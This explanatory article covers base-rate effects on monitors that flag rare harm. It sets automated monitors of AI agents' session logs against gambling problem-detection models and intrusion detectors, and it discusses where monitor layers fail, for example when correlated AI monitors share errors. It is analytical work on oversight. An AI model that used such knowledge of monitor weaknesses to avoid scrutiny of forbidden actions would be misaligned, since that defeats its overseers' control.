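# Base rates and false alarms in monitors built to catch rare AI misbehaviour

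## Why monitors for rare events raise mostly false alarms

A monitor here is an automated system that reads records of behaviour and flags those that look harmful, usually so that a person or a second system can look more closely. When harm is rare, most of what a monitor flags is harmless, even if the monitor seldom makes mistakes. This is because the base rate, or prevalence, which is the share of all cases that are harmful, is very low, so harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones. Even a small error rate among the harmless cases then produces more flags than all the harmful cases put together.

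Online gambling operators run monitors of this sort on their customers' accounts. The models are based on deposits, payment methods, games played and the use of safety tools such as spending limits, and operators use the results to approach customers who may be at risk. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers*, which used data from several operators and countries, found that frequent deposits within one session and the use of several payment methods were associated with a higher chance that a customer would later self-exclude, or ask to be barred from a gambling service.

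AI companies run monitors over agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or calling other software. The monitors, often AI models themselves, read session logs for signs that an agent did something dangerous or forbidden. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call such monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers use internally. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's first system of this kind covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes extending its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of agents.

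Gambling is a useful comparison for AI monitoring because researchers have checked models of problem gambling against a measure of harm that does not come from the models. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) matched the account records of 1,287 online casino players to their answers on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a nine-question survey scored from 0 to 27, on which 8 or more indicates problem gambling. *Self-reported Deposits Versus Actual Deposits in Online Gambling* lists three more comparisons of account data with surveys of this kind. The survey is also imperfect, because people misjudge or hide their own gambling, but its errors are different from the model's. Agent monitoring has no check as good. OpenAI said that its monitor caught every interaction employees had separately reported, but this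 is only a partial outside check because it covers only the misbehaviour that somebody noticed.

### The measures

Most monitors give each case a score and flag those at or above a threshold the operator picks. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. The threshold determines both rates, which together are called the monitor's operating point. Lowering the threshold raises both, so the choice depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

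Precision is the share of flags that are correct. It is easy to confuse with recall and the false-positive rate, because all three seem to describe how often the monitor is right. Recall is the share of harmful cases that are flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that are flagged, so a tester who knows which cases are which can measure both on a collection with any mix of the two. Precision is calculated over all flags, which can come from either group, so it depends on how many harmful and harmless cases the monitor checked. Precision is the measure that matters to someone who opens an alert and wants to know whether anything is wrong.

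Two further measures describe the monitor's scores. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a monitor is calibrated, about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% turn out to be harmful. A monitor can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, halving all of a calibrated monitor's scores ruins its calibration but doesn't change its AUROC, because the cases stay in the same order. A change in the base rate can also spoil calibration, although there is a standard correction for this.

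### From the base rate to precision

Suppose a monitor reads N cases. The harmful ones number N × base rate, and the monitor flags a share of them equal to its recall. The harmless ones number N × (1 − base rate), and it flags a share of those equal to its false-positive rate. Precision is the first group of flags divided by both groups together, and N cancels:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

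Bayes' theorem gives a monitor's precision, the share of its alerts that are real. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, apply the theorem to cardiac arrests and consumer complaints. They point out that precision falls towards zero as the base rate does, unless the false-positive rate is extremely small.

The formula is easier to reason with as odds, the ratio of the chance that something is so to the chance that it is not. Dividing precision by one minus precision removes the shared denominator and leaves:

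odds that a flag is right = (base rate / (1 − base rate)) × (recall / false-positive rate)

The odds that a flagged action is harmful are the product of two factors. The first is the prior odds, the odds of harm before the monitor's result is known. The second is the monitor's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely it is to flag a harmful action than a harmless one. If the prior odds are tiny, the product can be small even when the ratio is large.

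Take 1,000,000 agent sessions, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All sessions | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor raises 10,089 flags, of which 90 are correct, a precision of about 0.9%. A reviewer would open about 112 alerts for each real case. The prior odds that a session is harmful are 1 to 9,999, and a flag multiplies them by 90, to roughly 1 to 111. A flag is therefore quite informative, since a flagged session is about 90 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random, but the flagged session is still almost certainly harmless.

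Better recall would hardly improve precision. A monitor that caught all 100 harmful sessions at the same false-positive rate would have a precision of 1.0% instead of 0.9%. For half the flags to be right, the monitor could raise only 90 false flags alongside its 90 correct ones. That is 90 out of 999,900 harmless sessions, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, which is less than a hundredth of the monitor's current rate. A higher base rate would also raise precision, without any change to the monitor. If 1% of sessions were harmful, 48% of its flags would be right, and if 10% were harmful, 91% would be.

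Accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor sorts correctly, is useless for judging these monitors. Bulgakov and Turchin note that when 1% of cases are positive, a model that never predicts a positive is 99% accurate. In the million sessions, a monitor that flagged nothing would be 99.99% accurate, higher than the 99.0% of the monitor that found 90 of the 100 harmful ones.

The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is invented for the example, and nobody knows the true rate for AI agents, but it is not far-fetched. According to IT Brief UK, about 1,000 of OpenAI's tens of millions of conversations drew a moderate-severity alert, many of them from deliberate tests by staff, and none from real use drew an alert of the highest severity. Those figures also suggest that a very low false-positive rate is attainable. If all the moderate alerts, right and wrong, came to fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations,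 then false alarms at that severity cannot have been much more common than that. The count does not measure recall, however, and a monitor can always raise fewer alerts by missing more misbehaviour.

### What AUROC leaves out

Published tests of monitors often lead with AUROC, which does not change with the base rate. AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, and that probability is the same whether the harmless case is drawn from a hundred or a million. The curve behind it plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Recall is calculated only from harmful cases and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones, so adding more harmless cases of the same kind changes neither.

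AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, which makes it convenient for comparing monitors across test collections but a poor guide to how many alerts will be false. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports on a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. At its chosen threshold, it caught 77% of attacked sessions and flagged 19% of the others. About half the sessions in the test collection were attacks, so roughly 80% of the flags were correct. At an attack rate of 2%, the same detector at the same threshold has a precision of 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

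AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody monitoring for rare events could use. In the million-session example, the usable part of the curve lies below a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, which is less than a ten-thousandth of its width. Suppose one monitor scores half of the harmful sessions above every harmless one and scatters the other half at random, for an AUROC of 0.75. A second monitor scores every harmful session above exactly 99% of the harmless ones, for an AUROC of 0.99. At the right threshold, the first finds 50 harmful sessions with no false alarms. The second cannot flag any harmful session without also flagging the 9,999 harmless sessions that score higher, so it is close to useless for this job despite its much higher AUROC.

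### Axelsson's argument

The same problem arises in computer security, where intrusion detection systems search computer logs for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) examines how the rarity of break-ins affects these systems. It begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore the base rate, which is how common the disease is. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

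Axelsson imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It writes 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers about two intrusions, each of which touches around ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, two of which are intrusions. A detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be right. But even a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 100 false alarms a day, and only around 2% of all alarms would be right. Axelsson expected the security officer to learn to ignore all the alarms.

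The conclusion was that a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. Reported results should therefore compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions expected, not with the number of harmless events. A false-positive rate of 0.1% is a small share of harmless events, but when intrusions are rare it can still produce many more false alarms than there are intrusions.

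In the 1999 paper, Axelsson doubted that any detector could reach a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the intrusions. The 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, compared this requirement with published test results and reached a less pessimistic conclusion. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, but three came close to the target. Axelsson gave those three little weight, partly because one of the main tests had used simulated traffic, and the harmless traffic had probably varied too little between training and testing to cause many false alarms.

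Axelsson acknowledges most of the argument's weaknesses. The figure of two intrusions a day was an assumption. No experiment had measured how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so that part relied on studies of power stations and other plants. The unit of counting was also arbitrary, which matters for AI agents because their logs can be divided into sessions, steps or single commands. A reported false-positive rate means little without its unit. For example, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate per step that flags a session whenever any step looks bad will flag about 39% of harmless 50-step sessions, assuming errors on different steps are independent, compared with 1% if the rate were per session.

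The terminology is also inconsistent. Axelsson defines the "false alarm rate" as the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, but elsewhere in the same paper uses it to mean the share of alarms that are false. In the million-session example, the first is 1% and the second is 99%. Below, "false-positive rate" always has the first meaning, and a "false alarm" is a single flag raised on a harmless case.

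Monitoring for rare events can still be useful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, observes that acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector worthless, and looks for policies in between. The odds form shows that one option is to gather more evidence before acting. Suppose a second monitor, also with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, rereads the 10,089 flagged sessions, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. It flags 81 of the 90 harmful sessions and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 45%, but the second monitor misses nine harmful sessions that the first one caught.

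AI companies build their systems in stages like this. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a series of automated layers followed by a human response. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a two-stage search that flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for closer review, and ended with four models that had reached the open internet. The calculated benefit of each extra stage depends on the assumption that the stages make errors independently. Two AI models that read the same log may well flag the same harmless session, and in that case the second check removes far fewer false alarms than multiplying the two error rates would suggest.

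## Gambling player-tracking models tested against players' own reports of harm

An online gambling account records every deposit, bet and withdrawal, but not whether the gambling harms the customer. Many researchers use self-exclusion as a stand-in for harm because operators record it automatically. Others match the account records to players' survey answers, usually on the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), so they can count a model's correct flags, false alarms and missed cases.

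### How researchers build and test a model

Four of the PGSI's nine questions are about behaviour, such as going back to win back lost money, and five are about consequences, such as guilt, stress or financial problems in the household. "Never" scores 0, "sometimes" 1, "most of the time" 2 and "almost always" 3. All the questions count equally, so a player can reach the cut-off of 8 with "sometimes" on eight questions, or with "almost always" on two and "most of the time" on a third. Some researchers also use lower cut-offs. *Development and validation of a prediction model for online gambling problems* (Perrot, Hardouin and colleagues, 2022) classes scores of 5 to 7 as moderate risk and 1 to 4 as low risk. With a lower cut-off, more players count as cases, so the base rate is higher.

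The researchers take each player's account records for a period before the survey, often 30 days, and summarise them in variables such as total deposits, average stake and session length. Some variables are meant to capture chasing, which is continuing to gamble to recover losses. Perrot and colleagues count how often a player makes three deposits within 12 hours, or deposits less than an hour after a bet. Auer and Griffiths (2022) treat bets less than 15 minutes apart as one session, then calculate the number of deposits per session and the share of sessions that end with less than €5 in the account.

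Next, the researchers train a classifier, an algorithm that learns from examples to sort cases into groups. They give it the variables and PGSI results for most of the players, typically 80%. Common choices are logistic regression, which adds up the variables with different weights and converts the total into a probability, and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers then test the model on the remaining, held-out players, because a model that had memorised its examples would appear accurate if tested on the players it was trained on.

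The survey answers need cleaning too. In the 2022 data, 60 players had the maximum score of 27 but only eight had 26, which suggests that some people clicked "almost always" nine times without reading. Auer and Griffiths removed players with very short response times, which cut the sample from 1,287 to 945. In a later study of British, Canadian and Spanish casino players, a similar rule with a one-minute minimum kept only 1,743 of 6,352. This probably makes the answers more reliable, but the test then covers only people who take surveys seriously, while an operator has to run its model on everyone.

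### What the models caught and missed

The French study by Perrot and colleagues has the clearest counts. It covered 8,172 players of skill-based games (poker, horse-race betting and sports betting) and 5,404 players of chance games (lotteries and scratch cards). The analysis included only those who had gambled in the previous 30 days, which left 7,359 skill-game players and 5,079 chance-game players. Problem gamblers made up 7.4% of the skill-game players and 0.8% of the chance-game players. AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.82 for skill games and from 0.63 to 0.76 for chance games, depending on the PGSI cut-off, and was highest at a cut-off of 8.

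Among the 1,472 held-out skill-game players, 110 were problem gamblers. The model flagged 383 players, of whom 83 were problem gamblers, giving a recall of 75% and a precision of 22%. Among the 1,016 held-out chance-game players, only 11 were problem gamblers. The model flagged 96 players, of whom six were problem gamblers, giving a recall of 55% and a precision of 6%.

The chance-game model's flags were more informative than the skill-game model's, even though its precision was lower. A flag multiplied the odds of problem gambling by about 6, compared with 3.4 for the skill-game model. Precision was lower because the odds started at about 1 to 91 instead of 1 to 12. With the skill-game players' base rate, the same recall and false-positive rate would have given a precision of 33%. The ratio of 6 is uncertain, since one more or one fewer detection among 11 problem gamblers changes recall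 by nine percentage points.

The choice of threshold contributed to the false alarms. Perrot and colleagues chose the one that maximised Youden's index, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. The index weights the two rates equally, but the held-out skill-game players included about 12 others for every problem gambler, so a one-point rise in the false-positive rate affected about 12 times as many people as a one-point rise in recall. A stricter threshold would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more problem gamblers, and no threshold did well on both. The researchers also calculated the F1 score, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high. In repeated tests within the training data, the best F1 was 0.41 for skill games and 0.16 for chance games. Roughly speaking, no threshold lifted both precision and recall above those values.

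About two thirds of the 300 people wrongly flagged as problem gamblers in the skill games had reported at least some difficulty. Of the 300, 56 had scores of 5 to 7 and 152 had scores of 1 to 4. Those flags may still be useful to an operator that only sends a message about spending limits. This applies less to the chance-game model, because 61 of its 90 false alarms were players who scored zero.

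A model built for the gambling website of the Quebec government's lottery company caught more problem gamblers. *Using Machine Learning to Retrospectively Predict Self-Reported Gambling Problems in Quebec* (2023), by Murch and colleagues, used 144 variables from the accounts of 9,145 players and reached an AUROC of 0.825 at the cut-off of 8. *Development and 30-Month Revalidation of a Machine Learning System* (2023), by Murch and Kairouz, reports recall of 82% at the chosen threshold, both in the original 2019 sample and among 11,258 players surveyed in 2022. The false-positive rate was 28% in the 2019 sample and 26% in the 2022 sample.

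The Quebec sample may have been an easy test. Players needed only one bet in the previous 12 months to qualify, and Auer and Griffiths (2026), in *Using Machine-Learning Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling*, suspect that many of the low scorers had hardly gambled. A model can separate dormant accounts from heavy gamblers without learning much about harm. Operators would have little reason to contact dormant customers, so the false-positive rate among active ones is more useful, and it may be higher than 28%. The objection is plausible, but nobody has shown how much the inactive players affected the results. The French skill-game model had almost the same AUROC in a sample limited to people who had gambled in the past 30 days.

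Two studies of online casino players measured performance by AUROC alone. In Auer and Griffiths's 2022 study, 26% of the 945 remaining players were problem gamblers. A random forest reached 0.73 and another algorithm 0.67. *Using Artificial Intelligence Algorithms to Predict Self-Reported Problem Gambling Among Online Casino Gamblers* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 1,743 British, Canadian and Spanish players, of whom 27.4% were problem gamblers. The best of five algorithms reached 0.70 for Britain, 0.72 for Canada and 0.65 for Spain. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the best algorithm differed by country and was identified only after the test. The Canadian figure also comes from about 30 held-out players.

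Newer studies have not clearly achieved better results. Heirene, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting problem gambling among online sports and race bettors*, surveyed 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites. Models that used only account data had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.75. Their research summary reports recall of 65–76%, a false-positive rate of 16–29% and precision of 33–50%, which is consistent with 16–20% of the sample being problem gamblers. Because false positives remain likely, they recommend using the models to guide proportionate support rather than to label anyone a problem gambler.

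The 2026 study by Auer and Griffiths drew on 1,611 customers of a North American site, 13% of them problem gamblers. Auer and Griffiths excluded people who played only lottery games, which left 963 customers, 17.4% of them problem gamblers. Logistic regression, the simplest of the five algorithms, had the highest AUROC, 0.789. At the threshold used, its recall was 52% and its precision 23%. The published percentages are consistent with a test group of 193 players, including 29 problem gamblers, in which the model flagged 65 people and 15 of those were problem gamblers.

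The random forest in that study had nearly the same AUROC as logistic regression, 0.776, so it ranked players about as well. But few players scored high enough to be flagged, and its recall was only 10%. None of the five algorithms was well calibrated, and the random forest's predicted probabilities were consistently too low, so a threshold that seems reasonable would catch fewer people than expected. The random forest still classified 82% of players correctly, compared with 67% for logistic regression and 83% for a model that flagged nobody.

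They also tried to predict a more severe group, problem gamblers who answered "almost always" to at least one of three questions about having a problem, ill health and financial trouble. Only 44 players, or 4.6%, met that definition. Logistic regression caught 60% of those in the test group, but its precision fell to 5%. Every recall figure for this group is a multiple of 20%, which suggests the test group contained five such players. Precision is more informative than recall here, because it would have been low whether the model caught two of the five or all of them.

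The table sets the results side by side, all for the PGSI cut-off of 8.

| Study | Players analysed | Problem gamblers | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrot and colleagues, 2022, skill games | 7,359 | 7.4% | 0.82 | 75% | 22% | 22% |
| Perrot and colleagues, 2022, chance games | 5,079 | 0.8% | 0.76 | 55% | 9% | 6% |
| Auer and Griffiths, 2022 | 945 | 26% | 0.73 | – | – | – |
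| Murch and Kairouz, 2023, 2019 sample | 9,145 | about 12% | 0.83 | 82% | 28% | about 29% |
| Hopfgartner and colleagues, 2024 | 1,743 | 27.4% | 0.65–0.72 | – | – | – |
| Heirene and colleagues, 2025, account data | 1,470 | about 16–20% | 0.74–0.75 | 65–76% | 16–29% | 33–50% |
| Auer and Griffiths, 2026 | 963 | 17.4% | 0.79 | 52% | about 30% | 23% |

The Quebec precision is calculated from the other figures in its row and depends on a 12% share of problem gamblers that Hopfgartner and colleagues attribute to the Quebec study. The 12% may be unreliable, because their paper also gives 26% for the French sample, for which Perrot and colleagues report 7.4%.

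In all the studies that report both rates, a flag multiplies the odds of problem gambling by about 2 to 6, compared with 90 for the imaginary monitor in the million-session example. Most of the gambling models reach a precision of 20% to 50%, but only because problem gambling is fairly common among the players tested. In the French chance games, where it was rare, precision was 6%, even though the multiplier was the highest among the gambling studies.

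### The same model in three populations

Models that use a single operator's records typically have an AUROC of 0.75. That figure alone does not determine recall or the false-positive rate, so the estimates here assume that the scores of problem gamblers and of other players follow bell curves of the same width. The centres of the curves are then about 0.95 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them catches about 68% of problem gamblers and flags about 32% of other players. A flag therefore roughly doubles the odds that a player is a problem gambler.

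The next table applies those two rates to 10,000 people from each of three populations. The highest base rate comes from the three-country sample. The other two are the shares of problem gamblers among online casino and slots players and among adults worldwide. Both come from a 2024 meta-analysis by Tran and colleagues, as cited in *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025).

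| Population | Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-country casino sample | 27.4% | 1,863 | 2,323 | 45% |
| Online casino and slots players | 16% | 1,088 | 2,688 | 29% |
| Adults worldwide | 1.4% | 95 | 3,155 | 3% |

Precision falls from 45% to 3%, although the model has not changed. The number of flags falls much less, from 4,186 to 3,250, because most flags are for people without a gambling problem. An operator that tracked only the number of flags would see little sign that nearly all of them were now false.

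The bottom row is a calculation, not a forecast, because no operator monitors all adults and most people without a gambling account could never be flagged. But real customer groups can have base rates about as low. The rate of problem gambling was an estimated 2% among people who buy lottery or raffle tickets in the meta-analysis, and 0.8% in the French chance-game sample.

A stricter threshold helps only to a point. For half the flags to be right among casino and slots players, a flag would have to multiply the odds that a player has a gambling problem by about 5. With the same bell curves, a threshold that achieves this would flag 4% of players without a problem and catch only 21% of problem gamblers. At the 1.4% base rate, a flag would have to multiply the odds by 70, and a threshold that strict would catch about one problem gambler in 10,000. The exact figure depends on the extreme tails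 of the curves, where the bell-curve assumption is least reliable, but no realistic tail would make such a threshold useful.

The choice of row matters because people who answer a gambling survey may differ from the whole customer base. In the 2022 casino study, players took the PGSI unprompted in the website's "Responsible Gaming" section, where people worried about their gambling are more likely to look. Hopfgartner and colleagues acknowledge the same problem. In their sample, 26.4% of British players were problem gamblers, compared with 2.5–2.8% in national surveys. This comparison overstates the bias because the national figures are not limited to online casino players, who have a higher rate. Even so, 27.4% is well above the meta-analysis's 16% for casino and slots players.

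Randomly invited samples are still self-selected when few people respond. The French regulator emailed 840,797 randomly chosen players of skill-based games, and 1.1% completed the survey. The lottery operator invited 303,000, and 1.9% completed it. Perrot and colleagues consider their samples representative because the shares of problem gamblers were close to those in a French national survey, which found 4.0–6.2% for the three skill-based games and 0.8% for lotteries. This is reassuring about the base rate, particularly for lottery players, but the samples could still differ from the population in other ways.

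Volunteering could also change recall and the false-positive rate, which the table holds fixed. People who take a gambling test because they are worried, and then score below 8, may gamble more like problem gamblers than the average customer does. They would be hard negatives, harmless cases that closely resemble harmful ones, and the model would raise false alarms less often among ordinary customers than among these volunteers. However, problem gamblers who admit to a problem may be easier to detect than those who do not. In the 2022 study, 46% of problem gamblers had taken a break from play in the previous 30 days, compared with 12% of other players, and breaks were among the model's most important variables. The model was therefore partly identifying people who had already recognised their problem, and it might miss more of those who hadn't.

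### What account records leave out

A player-tracking model can only use the information in the operator's records. Ghaharian and colleagues point out that the same gambling can carry very different risks depending on a player's income, debts and personal circumstances. A loss of €1,000 may be trivial for one customer and mean unpaid rent for another. Long hours of play may be a harmless hobby, or a way of coping with distress that leads to missed work and damaged relationships. Operators cannot collect much of this financial and personal information under current social norms.

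A model that uses only players' records must give the same score to players with identical records, whatever its algorithm. Suppose 100 players have identical records and 30 of them are problem gamblers. If the model flags them all, 70 of the flags are wrong, and if it flags none, it misses 30 cases. The best it can do is assign each player a probability of 30%, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which 30 need help. Likewise, suppose one AI agent deletes files with permission and another deletes them without it. If their logs are identical and don't record permission, a monitor that reads only the logs can't tell the two agents apart.

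Several results suggest that missing information limits the gambling models more than the choice of algorithm does. In particular, the amount a player spends is a weak sign of harm without data on what that player can afford. Total deposits were almost useless on their own in the three-country study, with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.55. Problem gamblers had deposited less on average than other players (€524 against €708 over 30 days), although the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2026 study, adding the amounts that players bet, deposited, lost and won did not improve a model that used demographics and patterns of play.

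Heirene and colleagues tested this more directly in the Australian study. Models built on 30 days of records performed about as well as models built on six months. Adding survey answers raised AUROC to as high as 0.85. Nearly all of the gain came from one question about how satisfied customers were with their gambling, which on its own raised AUROC from 0.752 to 0.837. Part of that gain may arise because the satisfaction question was in the same survey as the PGSI, and someone who feels bad about gambling that day may give gloomier answers to both.

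Researchers also can rarely link a customer's accounts with different operators, so someone who looks moderate on one site may be losing heavily on three more. The French skill-game data did link them, through the regulator, and produced one of the highest AUROCs of any of these studies, but still left out gambling in shops and on unlicensed sites. Of the 27 problem gamblers that the French model missed, 12 either gambled mostly offline or blamed their problems on a kind of gambling that the data did not cover. Knowing that other accounts exist seems to help much less than seeing what happens on them. In the Australian study, adding the number of accounts a customer held raised AUROC only from 0.752 to 0.758.

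Perrot and colleagues also recalculated their results after removing the errors they could explain by offline gambling, other kinds of game, or a difference between players' past-year and past-month PGSI results. Recall for problem gamblers in the skill games rose from 75% to 85%. The new figure overstates what complete records would achieve, because the researchers removed only wrong predictions and kept any that were right by luck. Still, the increase indicates that a good part of the error came from gambling missing from the model's data.

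Some of the remaining error may come from the survey rather than the model. If a player hides a problem, a correct flag counts as a false alarm, and if a player exaggerates one, a correct decision not to flag counts as a miss. An AUROC of 0.75 against PGSI answers could therefore understate how well a model detects actual harm. It could also overstate the model's performance if the players who deny their problems are those whose play looks most ordinary.

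## Gambling risk scores built on self-exclusion, and whether they keep their meaning elsewhere

Few researchers have checked tracking models against what players report about themselves. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* (Delfabbro, Parke and Catania, 2023) reviewed 58 publications and found only six with an independent survey measure of problem gambling. Many of the others used a stand-in for harm, such as self-exclusion or account closure.

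Self-exclusion is a popular training label because it is easy to get. *The Efficacy of Voluntary Self-Exclusions in Reducing Gambling* (2023) cites a survey in which 96% of the 50 most advertised gambling operators offered it. Operators record it automatically, so every customer has a label. Ghaharian and colleagues note that the label also avoids the errors people make when describing their own gambling. But it records a decision to stop, which people make for many reasons.

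### Who self-excludes

Catania and Griffiths (2021), in *Understanding Online Voluntary Self-Exclusion in Gambling*, examined 7,732 British customers of the operator Unibet who had excluded themselves for six months. About 19% had been active for less than a day, and half had excluded themselves within a week of registering. Average spending ranged from about 200 among those who left on the first day to about 850 among those who left after one to three months. It was about 2,580 among 141 customers who closed their accounts because of a gambling addiction they had reported to the operator. A few very heavy spenders raise these averages, so the exact difference between the groups is unreliable. Some of the early leavers may also have gambled heavily on other sites. Even so, a model trained on Unibet's records would have had almost no gambling to learn from in many of the cases labelled "harmful".

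Surveys suggest that about three quarters of self-excluders are problem gamblers (76% of 259 on a European website and 74% of 269 in British Columbia's programme). The rest may be annoyed with the operator, bored with gambling, curious about what will happen, or hoping the operator will treat them better afterwards.

The bigger gap is among problem gamblers who never self-exclude. *Predicting Online Gambling Self-Exclusion* (Percy, Franca and colleagues, 2016) analysed records in which fewer than 1% of customers had self-excluded. Suppose that 16% of such customers are problem gamblers, as in the meta-analysis of online casino and slots players, and that three quarters of self-excluders are too. Then fewer than 5% of problem gamblers self-exclude. The estimate is rough because it combines different populations, but it implies that a perfect predictor of self-exclusion would miss more than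 95% of problem gamblers. Worse, the training data includes those gamblers as examples of harmless customers.

This would do less damage if the people who self-exclude were typical of all problem gamblers. If only problem gamblers self-excluded, and one in twenty did so however they played, each player's chance of self-excluding would be one twentieth of their chance of being a problem gambler. The model's probabilities would be far too low as estimates of problem gambling, but it would still rank players correctly. In reality, a quarter of self-excluders are not problem gamblers, and the rest have recognised their problem and acted on it, so they may play differently from other problem gamblers. The model therefore learns to predict self-exclusion, which only partly overlaps with harm.

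Account records don't seem to show why someone left, either. Finkenwirth, MacDonald and colleagues (2020), in *Using machine learning to predict self-exclusion status in online gamblers*, describe two earlier attempts to separate people who left because of gambling problems from people who gave other reasons. AUROC was 0.50 to 0.55 for customers of the betting site bwin and at most 0.57 for online poker players, little or no better than guessing. The two groups may gamble alike, or the stated reasons may be unreliable, since someone who blames the website may also have a gambling problem.

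### Two models, with and without balancing

Percy and colleagues started with customers of a company that supplied software to 10 to 15 gambling operators. After removing short exclusions and players with too little history, they had 176 self-excluders and a control group of 669 regular players. They trained four algorithms on 33 variables, most of which described changes in how often, how long and how heavily each person gambled.

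In such a sample, a model can be right 79% of the time by flagging nobody. The researchers therefore balanced the data with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of the rarer group, each somewhere between two similar real cases. This added 440 artificial self-excluders to the 176 real ones, for a total of 616. The table gives the results for the random forest, the best of the four algorithms.

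| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Self-excluders / controls | 176 / 669 | 616 / 669 |
| Classified correctly | 80% | 87% |
| Correct if the model flags nobody | 79% | 52% |
| Recall | 21% | 87% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 13% |
| AUROC | 0.79 | 0.94 |

The headline result, 87% correct against a baseline of 52%, comes from the balanced data. On the original data the model barely beat the baseline. The increase in AUROC is odd, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common self-excluders are. Percy and colleagues attribute it to the model making fuller use of the information about both groups. More likely, much of it came from the test becoming easier. The 52% baseline indicates that the researchers tested the model on balanced data too, so most of the self-excluders it had to find were artificial. Some of these would have lain between two real players in the training data,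 which makes them easy to recognise.

Two other results support this explanation. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, added artificial cases made with SMOTE to the training data only, and average AUROC across five public datasets rose from 0.850 to just 0.867. Finkenwirth and colleagues balanced their data without artificial cases, and AUROC hardly changed.

If 1% of customers self-exclude, only about 6% of flags would be correct, even if the 87% recall and 13% false-positive rate are right. Percy and colleagues warn that a gambler who closely resembles past self-excluders is still unlikely to self-exclude, and they advise operators against drawing firm conclusions from the scores.

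Finkenwirth and colleagues used a far larger dataset, a year of casino play on PlayNow, the online gambling site owned by the province of British Columbia. They compared 2,157 customers with a record of self-exclusion with 17,526 who had none. A random forest with 20 variables had an AUROC of 0.75. Its recall was 69% and its false-positive rate 35%, so a flag doubled the odds that a customer had self-excluded. Because only about 11% of the sample had self-excluded, precision was about 20%, meaning that about one in five flagged customers had done so. The label covered any exclusion on record, including bans that had already expired, so the model was partly detecting how people play after they come back.

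The researchers then varied the number of variables, the minimum amount of play and the balance of the data, and the random forest's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.76. When they balanced the data by dropping controls at random until the two groups were the same size, its AUROC went from 0.75 to 0.76, a difference that could be chance. Logistic regression rose from 0.39 to 0.68 with balancing, but it also reached 0.69 on the unbalanced data when the researchers cut the 20 variables to six that overlapped less, so imbalance was probably not its main problem.

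Balancing has a much larger effect on the scores themselves. A model trained on data in which half the players self-exclude learns a base rate of 50%, so its probabilities are far too high for a customer base in which 1% do. More players then score above 0.5, the usual default threshold, and recall rises. An operator can get the same increase by lowering the threshold. Finkenwirth and colleagues lowered theirs to suit their unbalanced data, and recall was 69%, compared with 73% on the balanced data.

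Medical researchers have reached the same conclusion with larger samples. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of work on the method, describes a test of 1,566 models on four health databases. Balancing generally failed to raise AUROC and led to overestimated risks. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-evaluates published clinical models, advises against routine balancing where doctors need accurate probabilities.

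### Calibration and the base-rate correction

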